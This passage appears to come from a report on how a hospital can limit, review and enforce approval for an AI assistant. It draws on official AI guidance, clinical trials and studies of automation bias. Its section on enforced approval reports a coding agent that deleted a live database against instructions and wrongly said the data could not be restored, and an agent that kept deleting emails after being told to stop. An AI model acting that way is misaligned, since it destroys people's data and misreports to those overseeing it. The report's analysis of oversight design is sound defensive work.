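| Waive a fee | Acting alone up to £10; acting with approval up to £100; drafting above that | £20 per patient per quarter and £2,000 a month in total without approval | "We have asked the accounts office to waive this fee. You still owe it unless they confirm." |
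| Accept supplier terms | Drafting | £0 | "Thank you for your terms. This message doesn't accept them. Only a numbered purchase order does." |

Quoting a price is safe to automate only when the assistant copies an existing price. The cost of a patient's whole course of treatment has to be estimated from how many sessions a physiotherapist thinks she needs, so a member of staff should give her that figure.

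A clerk approves each provisional date, as with any other patient booking. The 48-hour limit stops held slots from blocking the clinic. When the time runs out, the software should release the slot and tell the patient. If the message says only that the slot is "provisional", she may reasonably assume that the date is confirmed if she hears nothing more.

The assistant's limit for accepting supplier terms is £0 because the other terms often carry more risk than the price. A contract for £400 of software might renew automatically for three years, or let the supplier use patient data. The assistant can find such clauses and draft questions about them, but someone with authority to sign has to read the full terms. The purchasing system should issue an order number only after that person approves.

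These limits belong in the payment and purchasing systems, with totals counted across conversations. Huyut's simulated bank set its refund limit per conversation, which a customer of a real bank could get round by starting another conversation. The assistant should also use fixed text for commitments, because rewriting "we are holding" as "we have booked" changes the promise.

### When checking a refund costs more than paying it

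Unusually, the hospital can cap its loss on small refunds before it knows the error rate. Suppose 300 patients a month claim back parking charges because clinics ran late, the average claim is £6, and a clerk spends eight minutes checking each one, at a cost of £4. Checking then costs £1,200 a month. If the assistant paid every claim and a fifth were unjustified, the expected loss would be 300 × 0.2 × £6, or £360 a month.

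Automatic payment is cheaper as long as the share of unjustified claims is less than the cost of a check divided by the average refund. For larger refunds, that share soon becomes very small:

| Average refund | Paying automatically is cheaper if unjustified claims are below |
|---|---|
| £6 | 67% |
| £20 | 20% |
| £50 | 8% |
| £200 | 2% |

The table assumes that clerks catch every unjustified claim. They won't, so it slightly understates the case for paying automatically.

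It also assumes that people claim at the same rate when nobody checks, which is a less safe assumption. If people hear that nobody checks and another 200 claim for parking they never paid for, the hospital loses a further £1,200. This brings the cost of automatic refunds to £1,560, more than the clerks cost. Under the £2,000 monthly limit, the payments would stop after about 333 of the 500 claims, and clerks would check the rest. The limit per patient stops one person from claiming every week, and paying only to the card used for parking would prevent most of the invented claims.

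The assistant should be allowed to pay a small claim or pass it to a clerk, but not to refuse it. Paying a claim by mistake costs the hospital £6, but the hospital might never find out about a mistaken refusal, because many patients won't appeal over that amount even when they are entitled to it.

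## Safety decisions and ordinary decisions with safety effects

A safety decision is one where an error can injure people. The hospital can cap what it loses on small refunds, but it can't cap the harm when a nurse connects a patient to a faulty pump. Safety decisions include returning repaired equipment to use, bypassing an alarm that keeps going off, ranking patients by urgency, and issuing a permit to work, which might let an electrician open a switchboard once someone has cut the power.

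Most safety decisions fail the exclusion tests, so people have to make them. But some decisions that look ordinary also affect safety, and an assistant may already be helping with those. Excluding an assistant can also lead to injuries if it would have caught someone's mistake.

### Official advice on physical systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary advice for organisations that run essential services. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, wrote it with seven other agencies, from countries including Germany and the UK. Operational technology means equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. In a hospital, it includes the ventilation, fire controls and electronic door locks.

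The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Their main reason is reliability. A language model can invent a plausible reading or procedure, and an engineer who trusts it may run equipment in an unsafe state. Developers also usually build some randomness into a model's replies, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers may be unable to find out why a reply is wrong, which makes the fault hard to correct. If one system acts directly on another's output, an error can spread before anyone notices.

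The agencies mostly expect predictive models to be used near the machinery. These models learn from sensor data to do a narrow job, such as spotting early signs of a fault. The agencies place language models mainly in business systems, perhaps using data copied out of the control network. In the hospital, a predictive model might detect that the backup generator is running hot, and an assistant could then find the service contract and draft an email to the contractor.

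CISA and ASD's ACSC also ask for several safeguards:

- Operators and engineers take part in critical decisions, and the AI's recommendations go through the organisation's normal process for approving changes.
- Engineers define safe operating limits in advance and log what the AI does under its own identity.
- Staff keep the skills to check the AI's output by other means, such as a voltage reading or their own senses.
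- If the AI fails, the process falls back to conventional automation or manual control.

This advice is less helpful on planning. The agencies name maintenance scheduling among the tasks that language models can support, but a maintenance schedule also determines which equipment goes unchecked. In their hypothetical example, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs. The only risk they list under that heading is that staff might replace equipment too early. In a hospital, missing a fault that leaves an operating theatre without power would be far worse than replacing a generator early.

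### How aviation grades AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has gone further in matching safeguards to the AI's role. It divides AI into four levels according to how the AI works with its user. EASA asks the questions in the third column about AI in general, but they matter most at the levels shown. The hospital examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Main question to settle | Hospital equivalent |
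|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does any decision really depend on it? | Counting last year's pump repairs |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Do users understand its limits? | Finding a repair procedure |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Can the overseer realistically step in and recover? | Adjusting ventilation while an engineer watches |
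| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Who is responsible for what it does? | Adjusting ventilation overnight with nobody watching |

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that Level 1 has two sublevels, general assistance and help with decisions. A hospital should also distinguish between them, because an assistant that finds a repair procedure has much less influence than one that recommends a repair.

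EASA wants more evidence as the safety risk rises and as people rely more on the system. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without that check, the tool has to qualify to a standard that matches the risk. For example, if an assistant copies a pressure limit into a repair sheet, an engineer can verify it against the manufacturer's manual. An engineer who works from the sheet alone is relying on the assistant. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough on its own.

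Much of this framework is still a proposal. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA's draft rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA plans a second set for 2026 to apply them to each branch of aviation. For Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent, EASA was still collecting comments on draft guidance in August 2026. So even an industry with long experience of certifying equipment is still writing its rules for AI that only assists people.

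### How a postponed test can reach a patient

Some decisions that affect safety never reach a safety engineer because they look like routine planning. Examples are postponing an inspection, shortening a shift handover and asking a tired nurse to work another night. An assistant told to save time might propose all three.

This invented chain of events begins with a portable ventilator, which keeps intensive-care patients breathing while staff move them around the hospital.

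1. The ventilator's battery test is due on 2 March. The maintenance team is short of people, so the assistant proposes moving the test to April, because the order says "routine" and the battery passed last time. A supervisor approves this along with 30 other changes.
2. A technician notices that the battery is losing charge quickly and means to tell the evening team. The hospital has just cut the handover from 20 minutes to 10, and he runs out of time.
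3. A nurse agrees to work an extra night. She has had her 11 hours' rest, so the roster breaks no rule, but it is her sixth shift in a row. She doesn't notice that the ventilator's charger has come unplugged.
4. Near the end of her shift, she helps to take a patient to the scanner. A lift is out of order, the journey takes 25 minutes instead of 10, and the battery runs out. Unless the team has a hand-operated breathing bag, the patient could suffer brain damage within minutes.

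Nobody in this chain thought they were making a safety decision. The test, the handover and a rested nurse were separate safeguards, and any one of them might have prevented the failure. Each person who saved a little time saw only the safeguard they were weakening and could reasonably assume the others still worked.

An assistant can also repeat the same judgement across the hospital. If, for illustration, 1 battery in 50 would fail its test, postponing one test has a 2% chance of leaving a weak battery in use, but postponing 100 tests would leave about two. If the assistant's goal is to avoid overtime, it may well postpone the same "routine" orders again in April.

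Before letting an assistant propose a change like this, the hospital can ask:

- What is the inspection, conversation or rest period meant to prevent?
- Who will assume that it took place?
- What else would catch the problem, and has someone weakened that too?
- How often has someone already postponed it?
- How many ordinary things would have to go wrong before someone got hurt?

The supervisor who approved the new test date would have found the third question most useful, because it leads to the shorter handover. The fifth shows that, once the battery was weak, the only other failures needed were an unplugged charger and a broken lift.

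Almost any decision can lead to an injury through a long enough chain of events, so the hospital needs a cut-off. It could treat a decision as a safety decision if one or two ordinary events would then lead to an injury, with no independent safeguard left to prevent it. Under this rule, an engineer has to approve any real delay to the battery test. The assistant could still move the test by a few days within a window the engineer has set, and it could reschedule office printer repairs freely. An engineer also has to decide which orders count as "routine", since the assistant's proposals depend on that label.

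The same questions apply to staffing. A roster can satisfy every rest rule and still leave a nurse too tired to work safely. The assistant can show the ward manager how many shifts the nurse has worked in a row, but the manager should ask her how she is before offering another shift.

### The case against keeping assistants out

People make safety mistakes too, and the best evidence that an assistant can catch some of them comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

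Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that Penda built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The officer examines the patient and enters notes, a diagnosis or a prescription. When the officer moves to another part of the record, the tool reviews the entry. It shows a green tick if it has no concerns, a yellow bell that the officer may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the decision or leave it.

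Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits over eleven weeks, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The results are for the last seven weeks, after officers had had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
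|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The published figures imply that the doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the visits where the tool was not used, so even a 13 per cent reduction affects many patients.

The doctors judged written records, though, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Doctors who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and about 60 per cent of patients gave no answer. OpenAI funded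 the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial that used patients' health as its main measure. It included 103 officers and 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool prevented treatment failures.

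Expert reviewers rated treatment plans as appropriate more often when officers had the tool, and they linked no serious harm to it. But the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The researchers cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Individual cases make a stronger impression than these averages. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer says she would have missed it without the tool. Such cases may be real but too rare to show up in a trial of this size.

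Two deaths in the first study show that exclusion can do harm and that alerts do little if nobody sees them. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who didn't have the tool. The software had raised several red alerts in the background, which the officer couldn't see. An infant died after seeing an officer who did have it, early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't reliably appear on the screen. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, although nobody can know whether either patient would have lived.

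The case against exclusion is strongest in places like these clinics, where errors are common and no senior colleague is available. A hospital whose consultants and engineers already check each other's work would probably gain less. The Kenyan evidence doesn't contradict the cyber security agencies' advice, because the officers still made every decision.

### Why a second check differs from a first recommendation

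AI Consult comments only after the officer has examined the patient and recorded a judgement. If it recommended a treatment first, the officer would be deciding whether to accept its answer, and automation bias would make a wrong answer harder to notice. When a tool used as a second check misses an error, the person's decision is usually the same as it would have been without the tool.

Suppose an engineer misses 10 faults in 100 and an assistant misses 20. If the engineer inspects the equipment first and the assistant then checks the results, about 2 in 100 get past both, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If the assistant goes first and the engineer accepts its findings, 20 get through.

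The person and the assistant often make related mistakes, because the assistant can read only what the person wrote down. In three of the 12 safety reports that Penda investigated during the first study, the tool couldn't have changed the outcome, because the officer had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

A second check can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 Kenyan records from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The reviewers found actively harmful advice in 7.8 per cent of visits, and 67 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, officers fully removed a risk that had been in their original notes. The balance was favourable, but counting only the caught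 errors would overstate the benefit.

Penda's own audit of that earlier version had found no unsafe advice in 100 cases. At a true rate of 7.8 per cent, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, or the tool had changed in between. A hospital should therefore be cautious about a supplier's claim that its own experts found nothing harmful.

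The check works best after someone has made a decision but before anyone acts on it. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the next steps and felt uncomfortable taking them back. For a repaired pump, the best time is after the engineer has recorded the test results and before the pump leaves the workshop.

### When false alarms cancel the benefit

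In the first weeks at Penda, red alerts went unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, whether or not officers could see them. The rate among officers who could see them fell to 20 per cent after Penda made the tool faster and more reliable and began coaching officers. During the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

People are more likely to ignore alarms when most of them are false, and the proportion that are false depends on how common errors are. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. The table shows a hypothetical check that catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct decisions.

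| Errors in 1,000 decisions | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first row resembles the clinics in Nairobi, while the last is closer to equipment inspections in a well-run hospital, where the same check would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

Suppose the hospital's engineers make 10 errors in 1,000 inspections. If they investigate every alarm, the check reduces the errors to 2, at a cost of 33 hours spent on false alarms if each takes 20 minutes. After months of mostly false alarms, they may act on only a quarter of the correct ones, which leaves 8 errors. If they also inspect less carefully because they expect the assistant to catch their mistakes, they might make 13 errors instead of 10. About 10 would then get through:

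13 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.25) = 10.4

At that point, the hospital has no safety benefit left, and its engineers still have to deal with the alarms.

Penda reduced the problem by reserving pop-ups for the most serious concerns. In early tests, the tool had raised too many red alerts about details missing from patients' histories. These details were often relevant, but officers would have had to change how they worked too much to record them all, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The hospital could likewise limit interruptions to a few clear problems, such as a missing electrical test, and list minor concerns for the engineer to read later.

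### What to allow early

During early deployment, an assistant can do safety-related work that leaves the decision with a person:

| Work | What the assistant may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding procedures | Quote the current procedure, with its date and the equipment model | Check that the model and version match before starting |
| Drafting reports | Turn an engineer's notes and readings into a service or incident report, marking any gaps | Compare every reading with the original record and fill the gaps |
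| Raising concerns | Point out a missing test or overdue inspection, and put a hold on equipment awaiting release | Investigate, then keep or clear the hold |

The assistant may stop work but never authorise it. If it wrongly puts a hold on a repaired pump, the pump stays on a shelf until an engineer looks at it, but if it wrongly releases the pump, a patient may get the wrong dose. The hospital should enforce this rule in the software, so that the assistant's account can add a hold but can't remove one, sign a permit to work, silence an alarm or change an alarm's limits.

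Placing a hold is still an action, so the hospital has to assess it separately. A hold passes the exclusion tests only if it is safe to stop using the equipment. A patient could die if the assistant shuts down a ventilator in use or places a false hold on the only defibrillator nearby. In such cases, the assistant should alert a person and leave the equipment alone.

Staff also need to know that the absence of an alert doesn't mean approval. In the Penda study, doctors found treatment errors in 34 per cent of visits where the tool's final rating of the treatment was green. Penda had added the green tick because officers who saw no tick kept waiting in case an alert was coming. The hospital could show "check finished" instead, which ends the wait without suggesting that the pump is safe. The engineer then decides from their own tests whether to release it.

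## How to set up human review for each higher-stakes role

Most of the limits on the hospital's assistant depend on a person checking its work. A clerk confirms the booking, a ward manager publishes the roster and an engineer clears the hold on a pump. The hospital therefore needs to know how many errors these reviewers are likely to catch and what would help them catch more.

### How often people catch wrong advice

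Doctors missed many of the errors in drafted messages. Newer experiments test whether people also miss errors in recommendations. Researchers plant errors in an AI's advice and count how many people follow it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent and the others 84.9 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered the average even though some doctors may never have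 looked at them. Every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice. In another 29, good advice led them to correct a mistake. Time pressure made the errors caused by wrong advice larger but not more frequent. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0 per cent of participants from the American public and 3.9 per cent of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, followed incorrect advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

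A hospital needs a slightly different figure, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer spots. *EduPanel* (2026) measured this with experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors (55 per cent of the largest and 29 per cent of the smallest) and wrongly disputed 10 per cent of the correct ratings.

People also approve actions they should stop. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for things like spending money and deleting files. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its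 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. In that group, 148 unwanted actions went ahead, and people had personally approved 133 of them. The published figures imply that this group blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60 per cent for the group that decided on every action.

Reviewers may not realise they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. When the defect made an automatic check fail, participants readily identified the faulty work. When the automatic checks passed, they often missed the defect and were still highly confident. They had run general checks that couldn't have revealed it. A ward manager who only confirms that every shift has a nurse makes the same mistake.

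Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did a realistic version of their own job. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

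None of these figures predicts how a particular hospital's staff will perform. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most research on oversight for using artificial tasks or no data at all. Participants in an experiment have less at stake than a consultant with a real patient, so they may take less care. But in several of these experiments, a third or half of the advice was wrong, and a reviewer who meets one error in 50 has far less reason to stay alert.

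### Green's objection and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. The evidence suggested that people can't do the checking the policies require. The policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. When something goes wrong, an employee at the end of the process takes the blame, while the managers and suppliers who chose the system escape it.

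Green wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. He didn't propose removing the reviewers.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are often unreliable but thinks institutions can be designed to allow for this, much as democracies limit and check their officials. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and the right intentions. On this view, many of the failures that Green describes come from badly designed jobs. The better results among experts partly support this view, but the radiologists show that a skilled person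 in a familiar job can still follow wrong advice.

The demand for evidence is the part of Green's proposal that a hospital can most easily adopt. If a business case relies on a clinician reviewing every output, the hospital shouldn't count that review as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors the clinician catches. Public approval makes sense when a public hospital wants to use an AI assistant to rank patients, but it makes little sense for reordering gloves.

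### Four hundred proposals a day

Suppose the assistant makes 400 proposals a day and 2 per cent of them, or 8, are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of these errors will miss an average of 3.2 a day. At three minutes per proposal, the reviewing takes 20 hours a day, so the hospital needs about three reviewers.

The table shows what happens if the hospital changes one thing at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

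| Arrangement | Reviewing time per day | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Review all 400 and catch 60% of errors | 20 hours | 3.2 |
| Give all 400 to one person, who rushes and catches 30% | 7 hours | 5.6 |
| Review a random 80 | 4 hours | 7.0 |
| Review the 100 that software rates as riskiest, which contain 6 of the 8 errors | 5 hours | 4.4 |
| Have software block half of the errors, then review the rest | 20 hours | 1.6 |
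| Show reviewers better evidence, so that they catch 85% | 20 hours | 1.2 |
| Let the assistant handle only 100 cases | 5 hours | 0.8 |

Random sampling helps estimate the error rate, but it protects very few patients because most errors fall outside the sample. Reviewing the riskiest proposals protects more, as long as the software can recognise them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. With 400 proposals, that would be 157 reviews for the first system and 118 for the second. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

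Giving the assistant fewer cases leaves 300 for staff, who also make mistakes. But the improvements can be combined. If the assistant handles 100 cases, software blocks half of its errors, and reviewers catch 85 per cent of the rest, then about one error a week gets through and reviewing takes five hours a day.

Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If the hospital's staff performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would catch 3.5 of the 8 errors and reject 39 of the 392 correct proposals. Someone would have to redo those 39, and the reviewers might start to wonder whether rejecting proposals was worth the trouble.

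### What a reviewer needs

The hospital should decide how much time a reviewer needs for each proposal before it decides how many to send. A reviewer with six usable hours a day can check 120 proposals at three minutes each. The software should pass any beyond that to a colleague or hold them until the next day.

Rejecting an action should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. IMDA suggests asking for a written reason before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If the hospital asks for a reason only when people reject an action, approving becomes easier.

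Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the assistant, such as the referral letter or the supplier's original quote. The assistant's explanation is a poor substitute because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone.

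A clearer display doesn't necessarily make reviewers' decisions more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light still relies on AI ratings, and a green light on a wrong answer could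 reassure a reviewer who would otherwise have checked it.

A competent reviewer knows both the work and AI. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on language models and still lost accuracy when the advice was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those with more advanced radiology training had much lower odds of following a wrong estimate. The hospital should choose reviewers who could do the task without the assistant, and let them do it unaided often enough to stay in practice.

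Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse, and refusing mustn't count against them. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad rating but seldom changed their own. At the hospital, a ward manager who rejects a roster needs a budget for agency nurses, or she may have to accept it anyway. A clerk whose target is 30 bookings an hour falls behind whenever she stops to query one. Counting a refusal as completed work would remove that penalty.

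### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

The reasons for using an assistant as a second check may also be reasons for reviewers to judge before they see its answer. However, a direct comparison of judging before and after seeing the answer gave a less clear result.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they saw an AI's opinion before or after writing down their own answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing its opinion. The 3-point difference could be chance, because the trial was designed to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored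 8.9 points higher.

The researchers planted no errors, and the AI scored 87 per cent on its own. People benefit from relying on an adviser that is usually right, so the trial provides little evidence about cases where a reviewer needs to catch a mistake. Even with this AI, the doctors who judged first made worse practical decisions in 8 per cent of cases after seeing its opinion, and better ones in 36 per cent.

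Order matters for summaries too. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed readers most when they saw the summaries before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion. The same tendency would protect a consultant from a summary that leaves out a fainting episode, but it could also lead her to dismiss a correct warning.

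For referrals, the hospital should have the consultant read the letter and save an urgency rating before the software shows the assistant's flag. If the rating and the flag differ, the consultant reviews the referral again. This takes more reading time, but it gives the hospital a record of how often consultants change their rating after seeing the flag, and whether those changes were correct.

The assistant shouldn't see the consultant's rating either. In a sample of cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when the AI had seen them, and in 3 per cent when it hadn't. The doctor's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it had been told to ignore them. The software can avoid this by running the assistant on the letter alone and hiding the result until the consultant has saved a rating.

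Before a ward manager opens the assistant's proposed roster, she can note the hardest shifts to fill and the nurses who need a rest. She can then check the proposal against her notes, since she can't write a whole roster by hand just to compare. A buyer can likewise write down the quantity, highest acceptable price and latest delivery date before reading a draft order.

### Making the software enforce approval

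In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live company database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying the product, said he had repeatedly told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, a control that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

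Yan describes a similar incident. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit, and that a person may step in too late once an agent has started acting.

IMDA's advice to rely on system controls also applies to the order of steps. If an agent has to follow a set procedure, building the sequence into the workflow is more robust than asking the agent to follow it. For the hospital, an enforced approval would have five features:

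1. The assistant's account can prepare an action but has no permission to carry it out.
2. A named person approves the action on a separate screen, under their own login. A "yes" typed into the chat is only more text for the model to interpret.
3. The approval covers exact content, such as twelve infusion pumps from one supplier for £14,400.
4. The approval works once, and lapses if it gets too old or the facts behind it change.
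5. Without a valid approval, the software does nothing.

The fourth feature is a second check of the approval at the moment the action would take effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue. Before it goes out, market conditions change and the agent's trading limit falls. The software should check again at that point and reject the order if the approval is no longer valid. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading, but a hospital faces the same problem. A manager may approve a shift swap on Monday, but if another nurse calls in sick by Wednesday, the swap would leave the ward short.

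The hospital also has to decide when the assistant should stop for human review. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, where the work always stops at a fixed step, from escalation, where the assistant decides that it needs help. Publishing a roster or sending a binding offer calls for a checkpoint, because the hospital already knows that a person must decide. Escalation can add stops, for instance when two letters about the same patient contradict each other. It shouldn't replace a checkpoint, because an assistant that has misread a letter may not recognise that it needs help.

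Enforcement ensures that a person clicks, but they may click without reading anything. Nearly all the unwanted actions in Yan's third group went ahead with someone's consent.

### Review for four roles

The table sets out review for four uses of the assistant. The time limits are illustrative.

| Role | Reviewer | Evidence shown | Limits on the assistant | Record kept | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
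| Proposing rosters | Ward manager, with a trained deputy | Results of the separate rule check; each nurse's nights, weekends and consecutive shifts; refused requests | Can't publish; doesn't use lateness or sickness records | The proposal, the manager's changes and reasons, and the published roster | The published roster stands; the deputy takes over two days before the next one is due |
| Ranking referrals | Consultant cardiologist | The full letter, then the assistant's flag or rank with the passage that supports it | Can't book, defer or close a case, or extend a time limit | The consultant's first rating, the assistant's output and the final rating, with times | Letters stay in order of arrival; a second consultant receives each one a day before its reading deadline |
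| Preparing binding offers | Someone with authority to sign for the full amount | The original request or quote, all the terms, the total cost including renewals, and the remaining budget | Can't send; the purchasing system caps monthly totals | The exact text approved, who approved it and when | Nothing goes out; the draft expires, and the other side receives fixed text saying that there is no decision yet |
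| Raising safety concerns | Duty engineer or nurse in charge | The reading, the rule it breaks, where the equipment is and whether anyone is using it | Can put a hold on idle equipment but can't remove one; can only send alerts about equipment in use | The concern, what the reviewer checked, and the decision with its reason | The hold stays; after 15 minutes the software phones the next person on call, then the site manager |

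Ranking referrals has failed the exclusion tests, and the referrals row doesn't change that. In early deployment, the hospital can use this arrangement for flags on letters that a consultant reads anyway. It would need evidence from its own referrals before using the arrangement for ranking.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the people who should approve it are out of reach. That works for rosters and offers, where waiting usually does little harm. But a patient may be getting worse while a referral or safety concern goes unanswered, so in those two rows the case goes to another person. The hospital should test the on-call list on a Sunday night before relying on it, since some phone numbers may be out of date.

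The evidence column is short because IMDA advises keeping approval requests brief and making the risk clear, since long logs are hard to digest. For a supplier contract, the screen might show the total cost and renewal date at the top and the full terms below.

### Auditing the reviewers

The most direct way to test reviewers is to put known errors into their queue. The hospital could add two wrong proposals a day to the 400, such as a roster with a nine-hour rest or a quote with a hidden renewal clause. The software must block these even if a reviewer approves them. For referrals, the hospital should use altered copies of old letters, so no real patient's case contains a false statement.

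A few planted errors are not enough to estimate a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If she catches 6 out of 10, her true rate could be between about 26 and 88 per cent. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50 to 70 per cent, though planting that many at two a day takes 50 working days. The errors should also vary in size and kind, because a test with only obvious mistakes would give the hospital too high a figure, as the results from *EduPanel* suggest.

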